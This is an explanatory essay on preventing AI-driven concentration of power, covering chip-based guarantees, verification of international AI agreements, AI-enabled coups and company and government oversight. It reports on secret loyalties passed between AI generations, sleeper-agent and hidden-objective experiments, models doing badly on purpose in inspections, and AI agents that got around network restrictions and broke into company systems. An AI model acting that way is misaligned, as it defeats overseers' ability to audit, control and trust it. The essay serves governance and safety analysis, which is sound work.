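Patell and Guest see the locks as evidence that a state can credibly restrict some of its weapons. But the locks restrain individuals, not the state that owns the weapons. An article in War on the Rocks explains that the American system concentrates on preventing unauthorised use before the president gives permission, after which the weapons are supposed to work. The locks therefore don't reassure a rival that fears the president, who can have them opened.

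The locks can restrain a country if another country holds the code. An ally that seized an American bomb on its own soil would still need the code from the United States. The locks would restrain the United States only if somebody else held the code, and only some of the proposals for AI give an outside party that kind of control.

### AI that refuses to violate sovereignty

Patell and Guest's simplest proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specifications of American AI systems. The United States has already pledged to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. If training made AI systems follow this principle reliably, it would block any act of domination that needed the AI's help, from planning a first strike to running a campaign of foreign influence, and it would block more such acts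 as armies came to depend on AI. But an AI would have to judge what counts as a violation, and it would help with an act of domination if it accepted a government's justification for it. The American government partly justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran as the defence of another country, and Patell and Guest point out that a government could justify domination in a similar way.

Rivals would have to trust the company that trains the AI, the government that could order it to change the document, and the training itself. Developers could add a sentence about sovereignty today, and it might have some value as a signal, but this approach is far from ready to serve as a guarantee. Users still find ways to make AI systems do things developers trained them to refuse, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. Access to the weights is the bigger problem here, because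 the actor that rivals fear is the one most likely to have them.

Patell and Guest suggest procedures that would make it harder for a government to remove a model's guarantees quietly. The government could audit every removal, let very few people use the altered models, and require a public process for changing a model specification. But a government that runs these procedures can also suspend them, so they can't stop it from removing the guarantees.

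### Chips that enforce agreed rules

Other countries could hold part of the code if the limits were in the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose AI chips that check and, if the parties want, restrict their own use. The design, which they call flexHEG, works like this:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor.
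2. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can compare them with a set of rules.
3. The guarantee processor uses a secret key to sign statements about what the chip has done. For example, it could confirm that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model.
4. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a system that erases the key. It can also blow microscopic fuses that destroy the AI chip.
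5. The guarantee processor has to install an update every so often, perhaps every three months, or it stops the AI chip from working.

The parties can give the power to change the rules to the chip's owner or to a group of countries that must all sign each update. With a group, even the country that owns the chips can't change the rules alone. Permissive action links don't offer this protection against their owner.

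*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes two guarantees such chips might provide. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any country from getting too far ahead in AI, while a sovereignty guarantee would let a country get ahead but stop it from using its lead to threaten others.

The chips are better suited to preserving a balance of power, since they can count calculations. They could block the training of any model that exceeds an agreed limit. But if training methods became twice as efficient every year, developers could do eight times as much within the same limit after three years. Countries might therefore want a veto as well. Each bloc could disable many of the others' chips by withholding a licence, which would give a country that was falling behind some leverage to demand a slower pace or a share of the technology.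 Aarne and Petrie compare this to a less explosive form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It is still a lot to ask of a leading country, which would be giving its rivals the power to switch off part of its economy.

A sovereignty guarantee would require the leader to give up less, but a chip can't detect how people will use its results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, which involves the same calculations whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A lagging country would also take a bigger risk. If somebody later invented a dangerous technology that the agreement didn't cover, the country might by then be too weak to demand a new agreement. Aarne and Petrie expect such countries to push for a balance of power while they still have influence.

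Every country that relied on the chips would have to trust their design and the factories that made them. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open for anyone to inspect, with international monitoring of production and experts taking sample chips apart. A secret flaw could create the advantage that the chips are meant to prevent, because a country that learned how to unlock its own chips would be the only one free of the rules. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make enforced rules unacceptable to important states.

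They therefore lean towards chips that only report what they have done. If a country cheats and the others notice, they can immediately stop complying too, so the cheat gains less of a head start. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a country values the existing balance of power at 1, winning a race at 1.5, and either losing or a catastrophe at 0. If cheating first gives it a 75% chance of winning, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating is worth

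0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

This is almost exactly what the country gets by keeping the agreement. If slow detection raised its chance of winning to 95%, cheating would be worth 1.28. Aarne and Petrie say enforced rules would be the more stable choice if a few hours of cheating could give someone a decisive advantage, but they don't currently find that plausible.

Neither version would bind a country forever. Any state that can make its own advanced chips could leave by making them without the guarantee processor. That would take time, which would give others a chance to respond.

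The technology is still immature. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms and put flexHEG among those that need more research, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* mentions a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024 and about $4 million in funding. But an early prototype is far from a device that could resist a government, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that countries might spend billions of dollars to get around such measures.

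Cheaper versions might come sooner. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider changing the software on existing chips or adding new parts to them. Ansari cites an estimate that rules built into the chips themselves would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Even if the leading chip companies had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the new chips would not be widespread until sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari warns that by then chip production may have spread to more countries, which would make a common standard harder to impose.

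### Weapons that only work in defence

A country could also limit its weapons directly. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", automated defences that can't be used to attack. The mailing-list post *Re: Active Shields/Paradox/Drexler on AI Shields* quotes one of his examples, a system in space that fires only when it detects a massive missile launch, so it would be useless for attacking a city or blockading space.

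A missile shield might help its owner get away with an attack. The owner could strike first with drones or cyberattacks, then rely on the shield to stop the other side's missiles. Drexler suggests making the system unable to tell the two sides apart, so that it would also shoot down its owner's missiles. This would prevent a first strike with missiles, but not by other means.

According to Patell and Guest, rivals would need to know that the owner couldn't remove the limit and wasn't building replacements without it. Shields would also have to make up a large enough share of the owner's forces, since a country with a thousand defensive drones and a thousand ordinary ones can still attack with the ordinary ones.

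Both sides would have reasons to fool the sensors. The owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and a rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked. This could also spoil the negotiations, because each side would want a test that it secretly knew how to cheat.

A simpler rule would be harder to cheat. Patell and Guest suggest geofencing, in which a weapon disables itself when it enters a forbidden area. The weapon then only has to detect where it is, not who started the war. Their example is the American Minuteman III nuclear missile, but a missile that shuts down at the enemy's border can't be used to retaliate either, so a nuclear power would give up its deterrent. Geofencing seems better suited to drones that defend a country's own territory.

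Aarne and Petrie imagine drones run by AI systems that can tell offence from defence and refuse to take part in an attack. Their guarantee processors would let other countries check this. The idea would work only if both sides agreed on whether bombing an enemy's missile bases counts as defence, and if mechanics could not swap in an ordinary chip once a war began. Aarne and Petrie call it one of the most speculative ideas in their report. As of 2026, no active shield of this kind is close to being a guarantee.

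### What a rival would have to verify

To be sure that a country's AI can't or won't help it dominate, a rival has to know that the powerful systems it has heard of are limited and that the country has no others. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat these as separate goals, and Patell and Guest adopt the same division. Achieving only one is of little use, because even perfect limits on every known system don't constrain a secret one.

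The main difficulty with known systems is that an inspector who can see everything can also copy it. In theory, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a proposal from the American think tank IFP, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, can already confirm what software they are running while keeping the data private. Ansari notes that this doesn't yet work across many chips, and training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of them.

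*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, of everything that passes through. The inspector receives only the fingerprints, but can later pick some at random and ask the owner to produce the original data in a secure facility. The facility checks that the data match the fingerprints and come from the work the owner declared.

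If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, but if only one record in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3%. The design's main advantage is that the two countries don't need to agree on a chip they both trust, because each can watch the other's equipment through passive optical splitters. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The system is still only a design, and it would make it hard to send the results of forbidden work out of the data centre over the cables, but wouldn't stop the work itself.

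Even a complete record of how a model was trained wouldn't show everything it could do. An inspector would also have to test the model, and a developer might train it to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. The inspector would also need to know that nobody had changed the model after the test, since it is so cheap to train refusals away.

Finding unknown systems mostly means finding chips. If a country had ten million AI chips and inspectors lost track of 1% of them, the missing chips could fill a 100,000-chip data centre. Aarne and Petrie worry that a government could let chips "go missing" and plausibly deny knowing where they were. Testing the AI products that companies sell would not help much because, as Baker and colleagues point out, it can't reveal private uses such as cyberattacks or unsafe research.

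Ansari's ratings show how unevenly the methods have developed:

| Method | What it could reveal | Feasibility in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Which chips are at a known site | Deployable now |
| Monitoring electricity use | Where large computing centres are running | Deployable now, but can't identify AI reliably |
| Checking a chip's location | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering |
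| Counting calculations on the chip | How much work a chip has done | Needs research |
| Proving how training happened | Whether a developer trained a model as declared | Needs research |
| Joint approval of training runs | Whether all the required countries agreed to a run | Speculative |

Today's methods can help find data centres, but methods for showing what the chips inside have been doing mostly need years of work. Ansari argues that chips needn't be impossible to break into, as long as inspectors can tell when someone has done so, which is the principle behind nuclear inspections. That standard is sensible for most treaties, but a foreclosure guarantee has to prevent violations as well as expose them, because exposure may come too late if a violation produces a decisive advantage.

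Slowing a violation might be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long. A three-month run would then take at least 25 years, which should leave plenty of time to discover it.

Progress also depends on politics. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Less than a week later, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Researchers have been more willing to cooperate. On 24 November, Chinese and Western authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study of how the two countries could verify each other's commitments.

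### Inventions that no longer need the AI

A limit on AI doesn't automatically apply to what the AI invents. Suppose an AI that refuses all military work designs a cheap underwater sensor for counting fish. A navy could build a million of them and use ordinary software to track a rival's submarines, without the AI ever having broken its rule.

Patell and Guest say that to prevent this, a guarantee might have to stop AI from contributing to any technology that a country could use to dominate others. This would rule out much useful research, and nobody could list the dangerous inventions in advance. Aarne and Petrie think that checking for unforeseen threats to nuclear deterrence would eventually mean monitoring a country's entire research system. That might be more feasible than it sounds if AI systems running on guaranteed chips did most of the research, but few governments would welcome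 it.

A narrower guarantee could still help. It might block the most obvious routes to a first strike and force a government to take slower ones, which rivals would have more time to notice. This would delay a move to dominate without making it impossible.

### Limits that pass from one AI to the next

AI systems already help build their successors, so a limit on today's systems could be missing from the next generation. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system refuses to help build a successor unless it has the same limit and rule. If this worked every time, the limit would last indefinitely.

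Small failures would add up quickly. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on the limit intact, the limit would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. During an intelligence explosion, twenty generations might not take long. People could also get around the rule by building a new system without the old one's help, at least while they still knew how.

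A limit that did last through every generation would bring a different danger, because it would have to resist removal by anyone, including people who have found a mistake in it. Suppose developers taught AI systems never to help violate any country's borders, and a government later began to build a plague that could kill most of humanity. The systems might refuse to help stop that government, and might also refuse to help build successors that would help. Patell and Guest note that many researchers consider the ability to change an AI's goals essential for preventing accidents, and a limit of this kind would deliberately suppress that ability.

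It would also be a form of lock-in, much like the constitution-enforcing AI that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. The same method would work just as well for a worse principle, so a ruler who controlled the first generation could replace respect for sovereignty with loyalty to the ruling family.

Requiring several countries to approve changes to the limit would leave a way to correct mistakes. But if all of them had to agree, a country that had secretly found a way around the limit could veto the repair. If seven votes out of ten were enough, four countries could still block a repair, and seven could remove the protection from the other three.

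## How can control of AI be divided inside companies and governments?

Agreements between countries don't determine who controls the AI inside each country. A government could keep every promise to its rivals and still lose power to one of its generals, or to the head of a company that supplies its army. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and colleagues examine how one person or a small group could take over a country using AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and political strategy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to try, and that established democracies are at risk too.

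### Rulers have always needed other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn somebody. According to Davidson and colleagues, mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

A plot that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. If each participant independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody in a group of 100 does so is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI can do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is about 77%. Real plotters choose their accomplices carefully and influence each other, so the exact numbers mean little, but a secret is still much easier to keep among five people than among a hundred.

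A leader has to earn the loyalty of human staff and can lose it, whereas a developer could train AI systems to be loyal to one person. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this to happen by default, since many people will push for AI that obeys the law. But the instructions given to AI systems might not be clear enough. In one of their scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. This seems reasonable because heads of state often formally command the armed forces. Nobody finds out which the robots will obey until the head of state gives an illegal order.

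Replacing people with AI would also make a coup harder to undo, because strikes would lose most of their force. The new ruler could even replace the people who helped with the coup. The ruler can promise them wealth and office but won't need them afterwards, so they face the same commitment problem as the rivals of a leading country. This gives potential accomplices a good reason to stay out, but it deters only coups that need accomplices.

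Democracies could also weaken more gradually. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable than those that depend on taxpayers, and Davidson and colleagues expect a similar effect if governments can live on taxes from AI companies. Cheap AI labour would also let a government enforce laws it now lacks the staff to enforce, and it might enforce them only against its opponents.

### Loyalties that nobody can see

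A secret loyalty could put someone outside the chain of command in charge of the army. Davidson and colleagues describe how the chief executive of an AI company might do this:

1. The company replaces its engineers with AI systems that follow the chief executive's instructions.
2. The chief executive tells these systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the one after it.
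4. The army starts using AI systems that have the loyalty, and the chief executive can order a coup at any time.

Armies test what they buy, but by then the AI systems inside the company may have put a lot of effort into passing the tests. Doing this unnoticed would be very hard today because it takes a lot of technical work by people who might object, but those people may no longer be involved once AI does the work.

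Researchers have already built models with simple hidden behaviours. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained a "sleeper agent", a model that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, and the team that could only question the model did not. One experiment with four teams is weak evidence, but it suggests that how much auditors find depends heavily on what the company lets them see.

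Neither experiment involved a loyalty to a person that lasted through several generations of AI. It is also unclear whether hiding a loyalty will stay easier than finding one, since better AI should help with both. Davidson and colleagues worry that even if detection is no harder than hiding in principle, outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit.

### One person with the best AI

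Loyal AI is most dangerous after an army or government has come to rely on it. Someone with exclusive access to the most capable AI might not have to wait until then. Davidson and colleagues describe a company that automates its own research, builds a huge number of factories and robots, and then orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones when the government tries to break up the company. In another scenario, a president uses hacking abilities that nobody else has to disable some of the army's robots and take control of the rest. A plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could stop other forces from intervening.

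Davidson and colleagues expect access to the best AI to narrow in two ways. Fewer projects may be able to afford it, or a government might merge them into one. Within each project, security rules may keep the most dangerous abilities from the public and from most staff. The chief executive could still demand unrestricted access to be more productive, and the head of state could demand it for national security. If AI had also replaced the researchers, these leaders might be the only people who knew how capable the newest system was.

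One kind of control can also help someone gain another. A chief executive with sole access to the best AI research systems could use them to build AI systems whose loyalty to the executive no outside auditor could detect. Those systems could then give everyone else slightly worse advice.

### Who gives orders to an army of robots?

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers and governments to agree on rules for legitimate use of AI and to write them into model specifications and government contracts. Under these rules, AI would follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or insert a secret loyalty into an AI system. Government AI would not serve a political party's interests.

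They recommend dividing command of military AI so that no individual controls enough of it to stage a coup. An army could keep its ordinary hierarchy, with each lower-level officer in charge of a small group of robots, so that a general who wanted to use all of them would still have to persuade those officers. Or a large group of robots could act only on orders that several officials had approved, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones.

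The number of approvals matters. Suppose there are five officials, each with a 20% chance of approving an illegal order and a 95% chance of approving a lawful one:

| Who has to approve | Illegal order goes through | Lawful order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 20% | 95% |
| Any three of the five | 6% | 99.9% |
| All five | 0.03% | 77% |

Requiring all five officials to sign would stop nearly every illegal order, but it would block almost a quarter of the lawful ones, which no army would accept in a war. Requiring three of the five seems a better compromise. But this assumes the officials decide independently. If the president chose all five for their obedience, three signatures might give little more protection than one.

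Davidson and colleagues also suggest a hard-coded off-switch for autonomous weapons, so that people could shut them down remotely if the weapons attempted a coup. The switch would need protection, because a plotter who controlled it could turn off the weapons that would defend the government.

Buying robots from several suppliers could protect an army from a secret loyalty in any one supplier's systems. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of being compromised. With three suppliers, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 3%. But the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 10% to 27%, so using three suppliers would increase the risk of a coup if a third of the robots were enough to carry one out. The uncompromised robots therefore have to be able to stop the compromised ones. The suppliers also have to use AI from different companies, because a single disloyal AI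 could compromise the robots of every supplier that used it to design them.

All of these rules require someone to decide what the law means in a crisis. If AI systems followed the intentions of the people who wrote their rules, those people might have hidden ones. If the systems deferred completely to a committee or a supreme court, its members could stage a coup just by issuing a ruling. But human soldiers would probably ignore a court that baselessly gave itself the powers of the president and the legislature. If the AI systems relied on their own reading of the text, someone might find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues don't choose between these options, but recommend testing AI on an enormous number of strange cases before anyone depends on it.

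### Watching the people who build it

Rules in a model specification are of little use if a senior executive can secretly train a version without them. Davidson and colleagues therefore want security that protects against a company's own leaders. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. Immediately after training, the company would compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and store it in several places, so that people could later check whether anyone had changed the weights. A fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty inserted during training, so the company would also need independent auditors with access to the model's internals, its training data and ideally the code and its full history.

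Some legitimate research looks like sabotage. A scientist who wants to learn how to detect secret loyalties in AI has to create some, as Marks and colleagues did. An AI that refused all such requests would block this research, but accepting them all would help real saboteurs. Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing the work but logging it, checking it against the researcher's official duties, and requiring more people to approve projects that use a lot of computing power.

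They also want companies to share what their AI can do, who is using it and for what. Where publication would be dangerous, the information would go to many employees, government officials, expert bodies and legislators from all the major parties. Whistleblowers would have secure ways to report problems and protection from retaliation. The AI itself could alert independent people if someone asked it to help with a coup, though an AI secretly loyal to that person presumably wouldn't report them.

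Most of these measures rely on having enough people to keep watch. Whistleblower protection does little in a company where AI has replaced everyone who might have reported wrongdoing. Davidson and colleagues want human teams to keep control of separate stages of development even after AI can do all the work. That would slow a company down, and its leaders would feel pressure to drop the arrangement if a competitor didn't have it.

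### Who should have which capabilities?

The report's recommendations vary because some capabilities are much more dangerous to share than others:

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing development and use |
| Hacking and cyber defence | First the people securing critical systems, then a wider group, with several parties monitoring use |
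| AI research | Employees on several teams, auditors and evaluators |
| Strategy, persuasion and general office work | The public where possible, and otherwise company staff and boards, auditors, all political parties and trusted foreign governments |

Davidson and colleagues think the worst arrangement for a dangerous capability is for only one actor to have access to it. If everyone has access, terrorists can use the capability, but so can people resisting a coup. If several trusted institutions have access, each can see what the others are doing and respond. A single actor faces no opponent with the same capability, and may be the only one able to tell whether its AI has a secret loyalty.

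Giving nobody access to a capability might be safest if the restrictions were perfect. But if an AI has the capability and merely refuses to use it, the first person to get around the refusal becomes the only one who can use it. This is a good reason to let several institutions hold, or at least monitor, a capability that a company would rather withhold from everyone.

Giving a model to more institutions also makes a leak more likely. If each of ten institutions had a 2% chance of leaking it every year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% a year. That might be too high for a system that could design a devastating new weapon. Davidson and colleagues suggest that outsiders who can't have a capability should at least see the records of how others use it. This would leave fewer copies to steal, though the records could only help outsiders notice a coup, not resist one.

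Sharing an AI model isn't enough to divide control if one person has far more chips to run it on. An auditor who can run a hundred copies of an AI strategist can't match a president who can run a million. Davidson and colleagues say that trusted outsiders should get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. That access would have to include computing power to be of much use.

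They also argue against merging a country's AI companies into one government project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project could take more care over safety and protect its secrets better, but nobody outside it would have the expertise to audit it, and the army would depend on one supplier. They would want courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries to oversee any such project, and several organisations to sell access to its AI. The international projects that MacAskill considers would need similar protections.

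### Could a leader simply remove the safeguards?

A president or chief executive powerful enough to stage a coup may also be powerful enough to cancel the audits. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this risk but still expect safeguards to reduce the chance of a coup substantially.

They point out that a leader can't remove every safeguard alone. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and a chief executive can't abolish government oversight. Other powerful people benefit from transparency and shared decisions, so they may fight to keep them. This argument is convincing as long as those people have power of their own. But a government with enough leverage over a company could press it to accept new terms, and a company that the army depends on could put pressure on the government.

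It is also harder to justify removing safeguards that impose little burden. A leader who wants to abolish a ten-minute approval for the sake of efficiency looks suspicious, but the same argument against a three-week approval may be reasonable, especially in a war. Davidson and colleagues therefore want researchers to reduce the burden of these measures before anyone needs them.

Their most persuasive reply is that many potential usurpers are opportunists. A chief executive who would never spend two years dismantling a company's security might still be tempted by an army of obedient AI systems that already existed. Safeguards can prevent this kind of coup even if they couldn't withstand a determined attack. They also provide warning, because each safeguard a leader has to remove gives other people a chance to react.

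Davidson and colleagues also hope that uncertainty about who will be in a position to seize power will lead leaders to support safeguards. As with agreements between countries, this works best early, because a president who already controls the best AI has much less to fear from somebody else's coup.

### Loyalists in the name of security

Fear of a coup can help someone concentrate power. Rulers who worry about their generals often promote people for loyalty instead of competence, or set up a second armed force to watch the first. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), which Davidson and colleagues cite, the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that such forces make coups less likely to succeed, but that creating them can provoke a coup and raise the risk of civil war.

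A president might claim that a company's engineers were hiding loyalties in military AI systems and send trusted officials to replace them. Even if the suspicion were justified, the officials would then control the training process, and the president could have the systems openly retrained to obey the presidency.

It would be safer to choose the auditors who guard against coups the same way that people who approve military orders should be chosen. Legislators from different parties could each appoint some of the auditors, for fixed terms that outlast a president's. The auditors would examine what people and AI systems do, not whom they support. A government that insisted on choosing every auditor would be seeking the kind of control that the audits are meant to prevent.

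### What the companies have promised

Some AI companies already have rules against helping people seize power. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic observes that illegitimate grabs for power have traditionally needed many people's cooperation. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. But the constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

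OpenAI's Model Spec is more general. In the late-2025 versions, OpenAI says that humanity should control how people use AI and how its behaviour is shaped, and that the company won't allow anyone to use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. Rules like these could make a difference if training gets models to follow them and if they cover the systems that matter most. Outsiders can read the documents, but they can't easily tell whether the model on an executive's computer follows the rules.

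On 29 September 2026, several companies promised to add some outside supervision. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as President Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*), and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign.

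The accord is one page long. As The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* explains, it has four parts:

- An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives the auditors' reports.
- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around hacking and biological and chemical threats.
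- An internal team checks that the controls are operating.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced any means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does leave open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

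The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that on 3 December the companies committed to forming the internal team and hiring the auditor by the end of 2026, and to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by then. So it is too early to judge whether the audits will be any good.

None of the four parts is aimed at a chief executive who wants to misuse the company's AI, although a thorough auditor might find a hidden loyalty while checking a model's behaviour. The company hires the auditor, and the reports go to its own board. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so a board committee there would be supervising someone who can replace its members. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors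 too, because careful auditors otherwise risk losing business to careless ones. The writer is an auditor with a commercial interest in such rules, but other industries in which the customer chooses the inspector have had the same problem.

### A government can check a company, but who checks the government?

The American government can already make a leading AI company withdraw its models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to new models, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice.

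This episode supports the view that a government would notice a company becoming too powerful and act. But Anthropic was selling its models to customers, and it complied, so the episode is much weaker evidence about a company that keeps its best AI secret and is preparing to resist. An order to withdraw a product also wouldn't necessarily stop a company from using the same model internally, where Davidson and colleagues expect secret loyalties to begin.

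A president could use the same power to control the companies. Suppose a company refused to supply military AI that put the president's orders above the law. Even if the government couldn't rewrite the contract, it could hold up the company's next model on security grounds until the company agreed. There is no evidence that the June order had this purpose, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if they didn't know what standards the government was applying.

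In August the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting new models, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Only selected companies that might choose to take part would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of hacking tests would help people cheat. But the government could publish who makes the decision, what kinds of danger justify a delay and how a company can appeal, without revealing any test questions.

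Courts and legislators can check the government only if they find out in time what it is doing. Anthropic's models were unavailable for nineteen days, and a full court case would probably have taken longer. Davidson and colleagues' proposal to inform legislators from all the major parties would help. Contracts that let the company and the government each veto dangerous projects would also help, since neither could then use the most powerful AI alone. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people might oversee the September accord. If the president chooses all the members, the committee will be much better at checking the companies than the president.

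Foreign governments have even less say. According to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), choices made in Washington increasingly determine whether people in other countries can use the best AI. Dividing power between Washington and the companies would protect Americans from one another, but it wouldn't give anyone else a say in those choices.

### Someone who can say no in time

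Advice and audits don't amount to control unless somebody can act on them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and stop or limit it while that can still change the outcome. Those people and institutions must also be accountable if they fail to act. For an irreversible decision, someone must be able to stop it beforehand. At most AI companies today, according to the paper, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything.

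Companies such as Microsoft and Anthropic have published rules that their AI must never resist a shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is the right rule for AI, but it doesn't settle who can order a shutdown or who is accountable for failing to order one. They want every developer to say publicly who inside the organisation can stop a system, who outside it checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. A proper answer would include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and either a tested way to stop the system or an admission that nobody has tested one.

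A company could begin by publishing only these answers, without slowing down or revealing what its AI can do. Contracts giving an outsider the power to stop a project would come later, followed by laws. This order is sensible because the first step is easy and would expose companies where nobody has the authority to stop anything. But publishing a name doesn't restrain the person named, and a chief executive could truthfully give their own name in answer to every question.

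The power to stop an AI project should be separate from the power to proceed. Before a rocket launch, any station can call a hold, but none can launch the rocket alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment. With AI, this would let many people halt a training run or a military deployment, while starting one would require several approvals. Starting should be harder than stopping because a mistaken start could be irreversible, while a mistaken halt usually just causes a delay. The main exception is defence, where halting a system during an attack could be just as irreversible.

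A stop button also helps only if somebody understands the warnings and has the authority to press it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, they didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in.

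Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how long it takes to build a new system and how long it takes to audit one. If a company builds a new generation every month and a thorough audit takes three months, the first generation may have helped to build three more by the time auditors find a secret loyalty in it. The company could wait for each audit, let auditors use faster tools, or keep unaudited systems away from the development of their successors. If it does none of these, auditors may have the authority to reject a system, but the company will have already replaced it by the time they do.

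## What do treaties on Antarctica, space, the seabed and missile defense show?

The AI companies' promises are too recent for anyone to know whether they will last, but treaties have a longer record. Since 1945, countries have tried to prevent any nation from acquiring several prizes, including the atomic bomb, Antarctica, the ocean floor and a shield against nuclear missiles. Some of these bans have lasted more than sixty years, but the ban on missile shields ended after thirty, and the proposed ban on atomic bombs never took effect.

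### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The offer grew out of a report by its advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear programmes, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. So they proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and all such plants. Any country with a plant of its own would then be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others could seize the ones on theirs.

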